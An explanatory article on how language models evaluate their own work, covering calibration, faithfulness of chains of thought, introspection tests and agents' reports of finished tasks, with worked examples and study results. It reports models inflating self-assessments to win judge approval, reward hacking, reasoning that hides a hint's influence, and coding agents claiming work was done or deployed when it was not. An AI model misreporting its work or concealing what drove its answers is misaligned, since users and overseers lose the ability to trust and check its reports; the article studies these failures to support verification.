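# Machine self-evaluation: self-report, self-critique and external verification

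## The parts of self-evaluation and what counts as an external signal

Machine self-evaluation is a language model's assessment of the quality or correctness of its own output. It is a kind of self-report, which is any statement a model makes about itself, including its confidence, its reasons, its internal states and the work it has done. People rely on such statements because reading "all tests pass" is faster than running the tests. Developers also build self-evaluation into software by giving a model its own answer, asking it to find the faults, and having it write a new version.

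A model produces its answer and its report on that answer by the same process, so whatever caused a mistake may also cause the model to report that the answer is correct. An external signal is evidence about a model's output that comes from outside the model, such as a test result, a proof check, a retrieved document, another model's score or a person's judgement. How reliable a self-report is without an external signal is an empirical question, and the answer has shifted as models have changed.

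### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program then draws one token, a step called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of text generation methods, describes a common control called temperature. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely token, at 1 it draws from the model's own probabilities, and above 1 the probabilities become more even. The same question can therefore yield many answers. When a user asks "are you sure?", the reply is another sample, drawn with the earlier answer now part of the text.

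A chain of thought is text that the model writes between the question and the final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a parking lot that has 3 cars in it when 2 more arrive. The model writes out the starting number, the arrivals and the sum before it gives the answer, 5. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so the written steps can change the answer.

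Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters so that outputs with a high reward become more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. For each question, the laboratory sampled 16 outputs and rewarded those with the right final answer or with code that passed preset test cases. Correct formatting also earned some reward. It then subtracted the group's mean reward from each output's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. Training made outputs with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. The model's accuracy on a single try at AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The laboratory did not use trained reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking, in which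 a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

### A function, a claim and a test

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tried Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, on 164 handwritten problems with unit tests. One problem asks for a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd elements in even positions, counting from zero. The prompt includes three examples, in which the list 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 12, a list of five 3s should give 9, and the list 30, 13, 24, 321 should give 0. A single sample from the 12-billion-parameter Codex had a 0.17 probability of passing the tests for this problem.

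Suppose a model returns a function that adds up every number in an even position without checking whether the numbers are odd. Below the code, the model writes, "This function is correct and handles all three examples."

How much the user learns from that sentence depends on how often the model also says it about wrong functions. Suppose the chance that the function is right is 0.17 before anyone reads the claim. If the model makes the claim about 95% of its right functions and 95% of its wrong ones, the chance after reading it is still 0.17. If it makes the claim about 95% of the right ones but only 50% of the wrong ones, the chance rises to 0.28. (The 95% and 50% figures are invented for the example.) A self-report can therefore be informative, but its tone doesn't show how informative it is.

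Now someone runs the function on the third example. It returns 54, which is 30 plus 24, but the expected value in the prompt is 0. This proves the function is incorrect. The model already had the expected value, so what the run added was the 54, a reliable computation of what this program does.

A pass would have been less conclusive, because the faulty function gives the right results on the first two examples, 12 and 9. A user who tried only those would have accepted it. Accepting a wrong answer is called a false acceptance, and rejecting a right one is called a false rejection.

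### The stages of the loop

Systems that have a model improve its own work use up to five stages: an answer, a verdict (the decision to accept or reject it), a critique (text on what is wrong and how to change it), a revision, and a stopping rule that ends the process or repeats it. In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count three stages, combining verdict and critique as "feedback". It is useful to separate the two. The failed test above supplies a verdict but almost no critique, since "54 instead of 0" does not identify the missing check for oddness. A model can also write a fluent critique of a correct function.

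| Stage | Done by the model itself | Done from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Samples a first draft | Not applicable: this is the thing under judgement |
| Verdict | Writes "correct" or "incorrect" | Test run, proof checker, trained verifier, another model, person |
| Critique | Writes what it finds wrong | Compiler message, another model's comments, reviewer's notes |
| Revision | Writes a new answer from the old one and the critique | Another model or a person edits the draft |
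| Stopping rule | Keeps its answer when its own verdict is "correct" | Tests pass, a set number of rounds runs out, or an experimenter's answer key matches |

Not every system uses all five. Self-Refine has one model critique and rewrite its own draft, and Reflexion has a model write lessons from failed attempts to use in the next one. Other methods revise the answer without a written critique. In a model trained like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, much of the loop happens in the chain of thought, where the model can write a partial solution, write "wait" and recheck the algebra before giving its final answer.

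*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term intrinsic self-correction for a model revising its own answer with no external signal. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) keeps that definition and contrasts it with revision guided by retrieval, search, execution feedback, humans or other models. The term is best applied to a particular run, because the same method can be used with or without an external signal. For example, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, lists Reflexion under both intrinsic and external correction. Training also blurs the distinction, because a model that learned to revise from test results carries some of that information into later runs without tests.

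The stopping rule can determine an experiment's result. Some early studies used an oracle label, the known right answer, to decide whether the model should keep revising. Revision stopped as soon as an answer matched the label, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues object that anyone who already has the right answer has little reason to ask the model.

### Ordering the signals by independence

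External signals differ in how much they depend on the model being evaluated. Any ranking involves some judgement, but formal checks and execution are among the most independent. An interpreter that runs a function, a proof assistant that checks a derivation and a program that tests a schedule against its constraints all return the same result whatever the model claimed. Their weakness is limited coverage. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) cautions that execution-based checks depend heavily on the quality of the unit tests and apply only to code that runs. Simple rules for matching answers can also reject correct ones. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, give the example of "2 hours" and "120 minutes", which mean the same thing but do not match under a simple rule.

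The text of retrieved documents does not come from the model, but the model often writes the search query and reads the results, and it can make mistakes in either step. Kamoi and colleagues argue that if a system uses a search engine only during revision, the improvement may show only that search helps, since the same search could have informed the first answer. This problem applies less to a code interpreter, which cannot easily help before there is code to run.

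Trained verifiers, which are models trained to score answers, are further along the scale. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) distinguishes outcome reward models, which score a whole solution by how likely its final answer is to be right, from process reward models, which score each step, and generative verifiers, which write their judgement as text. A verifier is often itself a fine-tuned language model, and any independence it has comes largely from its training labels, which may come from answer keys or human annotators. Some labels come from models too. V and colleagues describe pipelines that count a step as correct if a language model, continuing from that step, reaches the right answer within a fixed number of tries.

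Another general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge has different parameters, but it has probably learned from much of the same text, so it may make the same mistakes as the model it judges. According to V and colleagues, prompted judges often do worse on reasoning benchmarks than verifiers trained for the job. A second copy of the same model with a new prompt is not an external signal in the sense used here, although the new prompt may contain information that the first one lacked.

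Human judgement is hard to rank as an external signal. It doesn't depend on the model's parameters, which would put it near the top, but reviewers often read the model's explanation before they decide. A reviewer who reads that the code "handles all three examples" and then only skims it is relying partly on the model's self-report. Running the code would avoid this.

In a mixed case now common in programming, the model writes the tests and a computer runs them. Suppose the model has misread the task as "add up the elements in even positions" and writes a test that expects 8 from the list 2, 4, 6. The interpreter runs the function, gets 8, and reports a pass. The code was really executed, but the expected value came from the same misreading as the function, and the right result is 0. Such tests catch crashes, typing errors and places where the code departs from the model's reading of the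 task, but they cannot catch an error in that reading. When a model reports that its tests pass, it therefore matters who wrote the expected values.

### Counting success over several samples

A model can give a different answer each time it is sampled, so a success rate means little without the number of samples and the method of choosing among them. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves with one sample, and pass@k is the share for which at least one of k samples is correct.

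To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues draw n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c samples that pass the tests. They then average this quantity over all problems:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n contain no passing sample. If one of five samples passes, six of the ten possible pairs contain no passing sample, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.4. Using the observed pass rate of 0.2 to compute 1 − 0.8² gives 0.36, but this method is biased.

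Repeated sampling greatly raises the chance of getting at least one correct answer. If the odd-elements function has a true pass probability of 0.17 per sample, ten independent samples contain at least one correct version 84% of the time. A harder problem in the same set, on encoding strings by cycling groups of three characters, had a pass probability of 0.005, and a hundred samples would contain at least one correct version about 39% of the time.

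But pass@k assumes that somebody can tell which sample is correct. Chen and colleagues compared ways of choosing a sample, using a version of Codex that they had trained further on correct standalone functions. With one sample per problem, the model solved 37.7% of the problems. With 100 samples, it solved 77.5% when unit tests chose among them, and 44.5% when the choice was the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token. The model is obsolete, but the comparison isolates what an external signal can contribute. The same 100 samples contained enough correct answers for a gain of 39.8 percentage points, and the model's own probabilities recovered only 6.8 of them.

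Self-consistency chooses an answer without a verifier by sampling several answers to one question and taking the most common. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that many different paths lead to the same right answer, while wrong paths tend to lead to different ones. With 40 samples per question, Wang and colleagues raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model of 2022, on grade-school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for that output gave 74.1%, so here too the model's own probabilities did not improve accuracy. The method also helps models trained to reason, raising DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 from 77.9% to 86.7%. It requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, and it fails when most samples make the same mistake. Kamoi and colleagues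 treat it as an alternative to self-correction, not a form of it, because it doesn't revise any answer.

Best-of-n samples n answers and keeps the one that a verifier scores highest. *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses the standard version, with an outcome reward model as the verifier. Best-of-n achieves pass@n with a perfect verifier and pass@1 with one that picks at random. Most verifiers perform somewhere between the two, but a bad one can do worse than chance, as Chen and colleagues found when they ranked samples by total log-probability instead of the average. A larger n also makes it more likely that the samples include a wrong answer that a flawed verifier scores highly.

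These measures matter for self-correction because revision also uses samples. One round of answer, critique and revision takes three calls to the model, which could instead generate three independent answers to put to a vote.

### Checking and solving

Much of the hope for self-evaluation rests on the intuition that checking an answer is easier than finding one. The satisfiability puzzle (SAT), which Stav and colleagues use as an extreme case, shows why people believe this. The solver has to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. For example, the clauses might be "A or B", "not A or C", and "not B or not C". To check that they all hold when A and C are true and B is false, one reads each clause once. Finding such a solution may require trying many combinations, and their number doubles with every added variable, from 8 with three variables to more than a quadrillion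 with fifty.

V and colleagues point out that the intuition fails for some tasks, which are easy to do but hard to verify. A one-line summary of a long contract takes a moment to write, but checking it means reading the contract. More important for self-evaluation, the easy check in the SAT puzzle is a fixed procedure that a short program carries out without error. A language model judging its own proposal does not run that program. It samples text about the clauses, just as it sampled the proposal, so whether the verdict is any more reliable than the answer has to be measured.

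## What models say about their confidence, their reasoning and their finished work

A model generates its self-reports the same way it generates any other text, so a report doesn't have to depend on the computation it describes. The two can be connected because each layer of the network computes numbers, called activations, that later steps can use. But the model has to learn that connection in training. Without it, the model can still write a fluent report, which may be false even if there is no intent to deceive.

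Models learn from human writing how to talk about their own confidence and thinking. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model learns how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they express it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, raises the same problem for introspection. Training text contains many examples of people examining their own thoughts, so a model can imitate introspection whether or not it is capable of it.

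Training on approval can make models more likely to overstate the quality of their work. Developers commonly reward answers that people, or models standing in for them, prefer, and a judge who doesn't check the work may like a reassuring description of it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from earlier research. In the SALMON project, the assistant began to append evaluations that described its own answers as helpful or perfect, and the developers responded by adding a principle against judging its own performance. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates the software environments in which other models work, learned to insert assurances of success into its simulated tool outputs. Its scores from a judge model rose, but its accuracy did not. Judges aren't always persuaded, however. In another test the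 paper cites, persuasive responses with no information about the task won less than 1% of the time.

### Stated confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Suppose a model answers 20 questions. It states 90% confidence on ten of them and gets eight right, and it states 60% on the other ten and gets four right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each level. The gaps here are 10 and 20 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.15. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

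(8 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9² + 4 × 0.4² + 6 × 0.6²) / 20 = 0.225

Lower is better for both measures, but they can rank models differently. Suppose another model gets the same 12 questions right and states 60% every time. Its ECE is a perfect 0, although its confidence doesn't help anyone find its eight mistakes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns about this problem. The second model's Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than the first model's. A third measure, AUROC, depends only on the order of the confidence values. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first model scores 0.71 and the second scores 0.5, which is no better than chance.

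Researchers can get a confidence figure from a model by reading the probability it assigned to its answer or by asking it to state a percentage. The first method works best when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) used it on questions from the United States medical licensing examination. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right 55% of the time at a similar probability. The second method works with any model, including commercial ones whose probabilities are hidden.

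*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, found that the larger models of that time were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. For open-ended questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was right, which they called P(True). They also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before proposing one. These predictions carried over only partly to new kinds of task, where they were less well calibrated.

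Later stages of training can damage calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model: the original, one fine-tuned on example answers, and one then trained further with direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. It measures confidence as the probability that the model gives to answers with the same meaning, however they are worded. The preference-trained version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. The paper's explanation is that ordinary next-token training uses a "proper" loss, under which a model does best by matching the true probabilities, while preference optimization lacks this property. One family of small models is weak evidence for a general rule, but the same mechanism would apply to larger models.

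Asking a model for its confidence as a percentage sometimes works better than using its token probabilities. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), work from 2023 found that the stated confidence of models trained on human feedback could be better calibrated than their probabilities, though still too high when the prompt was naive. The method works badly in small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which mostly state more than 90% confidence whether they are right or wrong. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better.

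The same paper describes research from 2026 on where these numbers come from inside a network. One group found that a confidence signal forms while the model generates its answer, stays in the activations near that answer, and feeds the percentage the model later states. Miao and Ungar found that activations encode calibration and stated confidence along perpendicular directions. This would explain how a network can contain useful information about its likely mistakes and still state 95% confidence in one of them. It also suggests that training could improve the connection. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports some success with training that rewarded justified confidence and penalised confident errors. Afterwards, the model stated low confidence in most of its errors, and its reasoning accuracy didn't suffer.

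Current models vary widely in how well they state their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private four-option questions. Some were unknowable by design, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on a particular day. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best at 0.103, close to the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small recent model, scored 0.367. Longer reasoning helped OpenAI's GPT-5 up to a point, with scores of 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high.

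Good calibration on one task is weak evidence of good calibration on another. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026, was almost perfectly calibrated at telling real portraits from AI-generated ones. Its mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while some models tested a month earlier were overconfident by almost 30 points. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that the same model reported 90–100% confidence in nearly all its answers to questions that required searching through documents. Its mean confidence in those answers was 98.5%, but 82.9% of them were right.

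The gap was far larger in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of resolving in one or two focused sessions, and to give a probability for each. Over the next three weeks, the model worked on them using web search, numerical computation and parallel copies of itself. The researchers then excluded problems that were badly stated or had been solved before the forecasts, leaving 87. The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of these, but it solved nine. The Lean proof checker accepted all nine proofs, though some of the harder ones assume geometric facts that Lean's library does not yet contain.

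| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The selection of problems probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because a list of the conjectures that a model rates at 50% or more will include its overestimates and leave out its underestimates. But selection can hardly account for a gap between 62% and 10%. Khaitan and colleagues observe that the model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction of a problem as nearly a full proof. The probabilities were more useful for ranking the conjectures than as estimates, with an AUROC of 0.714, about the same as the first model's in the 20-question example.

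Models from different developers err in different directions when they state their confidence. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name the author of a piece of writing. The Claude models were underconfident, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated an average confidence of 43% and was right 5% of the time.

### The reasons in a chain of thought

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes what led to the answer. Researchers can't usually observe what led to the answer directly, so they plant a cause and check whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) did this with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question without a hint, then again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. For example, hints attributed the wrong option to a Stanford professor, to the model's own answer in an earlier conversation,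 or to unauthorised access to the answer key. Young counted a hint as influencing the model if the answer changed to the hinted option, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint.

It did so in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5%.

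Young took the design from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one that tested Codex), which found much lower rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In Young's test DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that the judge defined acknowledgement more broadly. The results also depended heavily on the choice of judge. A second method, which combined keyword rules with a panel of three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. It gave a rate of 98.9% for Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 68.3% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. The two methods also disagreed about whether models were good or bad at acknowledging the professor, and Young did not check either against human labels. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but under either method a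 sizeable minority of the changed answers came with reasoning that left out the reason for the change.

Young also searched for hint-related keywords in the models' reasoning and final answers. They appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, meaning that the models recognise the hint's influence and keep it out of the answer. Another possible explanation is that the prompt asked the model to select one option, and a short answer has little room to explain the choice. In either case, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not find out about the hint.

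These tests depend on artificial hints, but similar failures occur without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies, such as a model using different arguments to support the same answer to two contradictory questions. If a model answers "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, its geographical arguments probably didn't determine its answers. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others in this study, but not entirely faithful.

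A mention of the hint doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is a true account either. A more direct test is to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Young describes earlier work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut Claude models' reasoning short or added mistakes to it. How much the answer depended on the written steps varied substantially from task to task. On some tasks the model uses those steps to reach its answer, as in the parking-lot example, where the sum follows from the written numbers, but on others it would have given the same answer anyway.

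Interpretability research offers another check on self-reports by studying a network's internal computations directly. Lindsey notes that such research has found models inaccurately describing how they calculate. This is unsurprising because explanations of school arithmetic are common in training text, so a model can recite how to carry a digit regardless of how its layers computed the sum.

Young cites work by Baker and colleagues arguing that reasoning text can help with oversight by revealing bad behaviour, even if it doesn't mirror the computation exactly. But training may make the text less useful. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning made models rely more on hints that earned a reward, and the models mentioned those hints less than 2% of the time.

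### Reports about internal states

Privileged access is a way of knowing about one's own states that outsiders lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains it with the example of hunger. People know whether they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while others have to infer it from what they do and say. If models had privileged access, their self-reports could contain information that nobody could get by studying their outputs. Without it, their self-reports would be more like a well-informed outsider's account.

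Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for introspection by having models predict their own behaviour. For example, a model had to predict the second character of its output if it were asked to complete a given sentence. Without special training, models did no better than if they had always guessed the most common answer. After fine-tuning on 30,000 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of questions rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on the same records of Llama 70B's behaviour that Llama was trained on. Llama predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was the stronger model. When further fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match. The ability did not extend to tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story.

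*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) found the opposite in 21 open models with no special training. It compared the probabilities a model assigned to two sentences with the model's reply when asked which was better English. Both methods usually picked the grammatical sentence, but they agreed only weakly on the harder pairs. A model's replies predicted its own probabilities only about as well as they predicted those of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to judge the sampling temperature used to generate their text. They did no better than chance and no better than other models that read the same text. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), suggests that apparent introspection of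 this kind may be general reasoning about how language models behave.

Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behavior and tested them on properties of short outputs, while Song and colleagues looked for an ability that ordinary training would have had to produce on its own. Their findings can both be right if developers can train privileged access into a model for narrow purposes and it is mostly absent otherwise.

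Lindsey's experiments at Anthropic tested whether Claude could detect a concept injected into its activations. To make a vector for "all caps", Lindsey recorded the activations on text in capital letters and subtracted those on a control text. He then added this vector to the activations while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In one case Claude Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting, and it did so before the injection could have affected any text for it to read back. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named injected concepts about 20% of the time when the injection was at a suitable layer and strength.

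In another experiment, Lindsey tested the model's account of its own intentions by inserting an out-of-place word, "bread", into its side of a conversation. The model afterwards called the word an accident. But when he had also injected the vector for "bread" into the earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account therefore depended on its activations as well as on the text, though the injection led it to claim a word it had not chosen. Lindsey calls this introspective capacity "highly unreliable" and says that failures remain the norm.

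*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that a model could pass Lindsey's test just by registering that something was unusual, without monitoring its own activations. The researchers added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, with no change to the activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed the original kind of test, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts too. They still couldn't tell altered prompts from injected thoughts when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a separate option. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the control on the Claude versions that Lindsey tested, and general sensitivity to oddness doesn't explain how those versions could name the concept. It therefore remains possible, but not established, that the models only notice something unusual.

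Even on the generous reading, the best result is 20% for single concepts under favourable laboratory conditions. Someone who asks a model why it deleted a file relies on a much more demanding kind of report.

### Claims of finished work

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, for example by editing files and running commands. Its user often reads only the final message. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, even though the agents had less information beforehand. The differences were not always significant.

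Transcripts show how an optimistic report can come about. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on machine-learning research, one agent was trying to improve a method for reusing past experience in reinforcement learning. It wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. It made this and similar statements right after changing some code or launching a job, before it had tested anything.

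The best estimate of how often this happens in ordinary work comes from Yang and colleagues. They took 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and compared every claim with the record of what the agent had done. In 162 reports (37.2%), at least one claim was unfaithful, meaning that the record contradicted it or that it went beyond what the record supported, and 57 reports contained three or more such claims. An unfaithful claim is not necessarily false, since an unsupported claim can turn out to be true. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

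Yang and colleagues studied a separate set of 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user objected. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, while only 3.8% misreported whether or when the agent had done something, or what a particular action had changed. The set leaves out mistakes that no user noticed, so the proportions may differ among reports in general.

In most of the examples, the agent had done real work but claimed more than that work showed. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user wanted updated had not changed. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a status message about the previous version. A third tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real service and assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung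 on the user's next try. After a user challenged such a claim, resolving it took a median of three more messages from the user, and one case in ten took nine or more.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares the final messages of four coding agents with the results of tests the agents could not see, and confirms 13 claims of completion that the results did not support. In one, the agent truthfully reported that its own test passed, but the code failed all three hidden tests. In another message, the agent first said that both functions were implemented, then admitted that its tests failed because a package was missing. Whether that counts as a false report is a matter of judgement, and the study overturned two of its 15 initial flags on review.

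In *Truthgate* (2026), by contrast, the small model Qwen3.5-4B never hid a failure in 36 runs on programming tasks that contradictory tests had made impossible. This puts the likely rate of concealment in this set-up below about 8%. When the prompt forbade editing the tests and added "If the tests cannot all pass, say so", the model reported the failure in all 12 runs. Without that sentence, it submitted the task as "done" in 4 of 12 runs, though it disclosed the problem in its report each time.

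This result and the SWE-chat cases may both depend on whether the agent knew about the failure. The Truthgate agent could see that tests were failing and only had to repeat this to report accurately. The agents in SWE-chat often saw tests pass and commands succeed, and the failure was in something they hadn't checked. If so, instructions to be honest will help with failures the agent knows about but do much less about those it hasn't noticed.

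Developers can also reward a model's report on its work separately from the work itself. In December 2025 OpenAI described training models to confess misbehaviour. To reward honest confessions, developers need some way to tell whether a confession is true, and a model cannot be expected to confess to a mistake it has not detected.

### Using a self-report to decide where to look

A model's stated confidence can help people decide where to spend effort, even when the numbers are far too high. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, the model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only a few problems would have done better to start with the first group. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only nine successes, some of them on closely related problems.

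A model's stated confidence can also help filter out wrong answers. In the authorship test, GPT-6.1 Sol named the right person in 10.9% of its answers. It gave a confidence of 25% or more to 16% of its answers, and 52.2% of those were right. For Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, the same cut-off raised accuracy from 16.7% to 52.8%. The stated confidence alone doesn't show how accurate the filtered answers will be. Measuring that required texts with known authors, and a different task would need its own test set.

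A work report is most useful as a list of claims to check against the record. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to split a report into claims, look up each one in the log of the agent's actions and return its judgement with the evidence. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the same log and just asked it to find any unfaithful claims, it found 59.7% of them. The detector, which also had their list of common failures, found 87.0%, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. In one false alarm, the agent had reported that an installation command created a file. The log showed that the file was missing beforehand and that the command succeeded, but the agent had never checked whether the file was there afterwards.

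## How well models judge and locate errors in their own answers

Researchers can evaluate a judge like any other classifier, by the share of wrong answers it accepts (its false acceptance rate) and the share of right answers it rejects (its false rejection rate). Overall accuracy doesn't show which kind of error is more common. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A judge that accepts everything is 80% accurate, with a false acceptance rate of 100% and a false rejection rate of 0. A stricter judge that rejects all 20 wrong answers and 20 of the right ones is also 80% accurate, but its false acceptance rate is 0 and its false rejection rate is 25%. In a loop that revises every rejected answer, the lenient judge would trigger no revisions, while the strict one would send back 40 answers, half of which were already right.

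Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested eight open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on questions in mathematics, science and common sense. Each model judged its own answer and revised it if the verdict was "incorrect". The researchers also sampled nine verdicts per answer and tried three rules for combining them. The table shows the break rate, which is the share of right answers that revision made wrong, and the fix rate, which is the share of wrong answers that revision made right.

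| When the model revises | False acceptance | False rejection | Break rate | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single verdict is "incorrect" | 31.7% | 33.1% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine is "incorrect" | 5.4% | 69.1% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Most of nine are "incorrect" | 29.8% | 30.1% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine are "incorrect" | 65.3% | 5.4% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

Switching between the rules mostly reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, and the break rate is higher than the fix rate under all of them. The break rate is a share of the answers that were initially right, and the fix rate is a share of those that were initially wrong, so the effect on a model's score depends on its initial accuracy. At the single-verdict rates, revision raises the score if initial accuracy is below about 36% and lowers it if accuracy is above that.

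Over repeated rounds, the accuracy of the verdicts mostly stayed between 60% and 80%, but the models became much worse at recognising right answers. The questions still in the loop after several rounds are probably hard ones with mostly wrong answers, so a model that rejects nearly everything can still look accurate.

### Choosing among several answers

*The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain, ICML 2026) tested whether models can pick out their own right answers. It used 86 AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers that a program can mark without error. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, produced at least one right answer in eight samples on 47 problems (54.7%), but it picked a right one on only 36 (41.9%). On the other 11, it chose a wrong answer when a right one was available.

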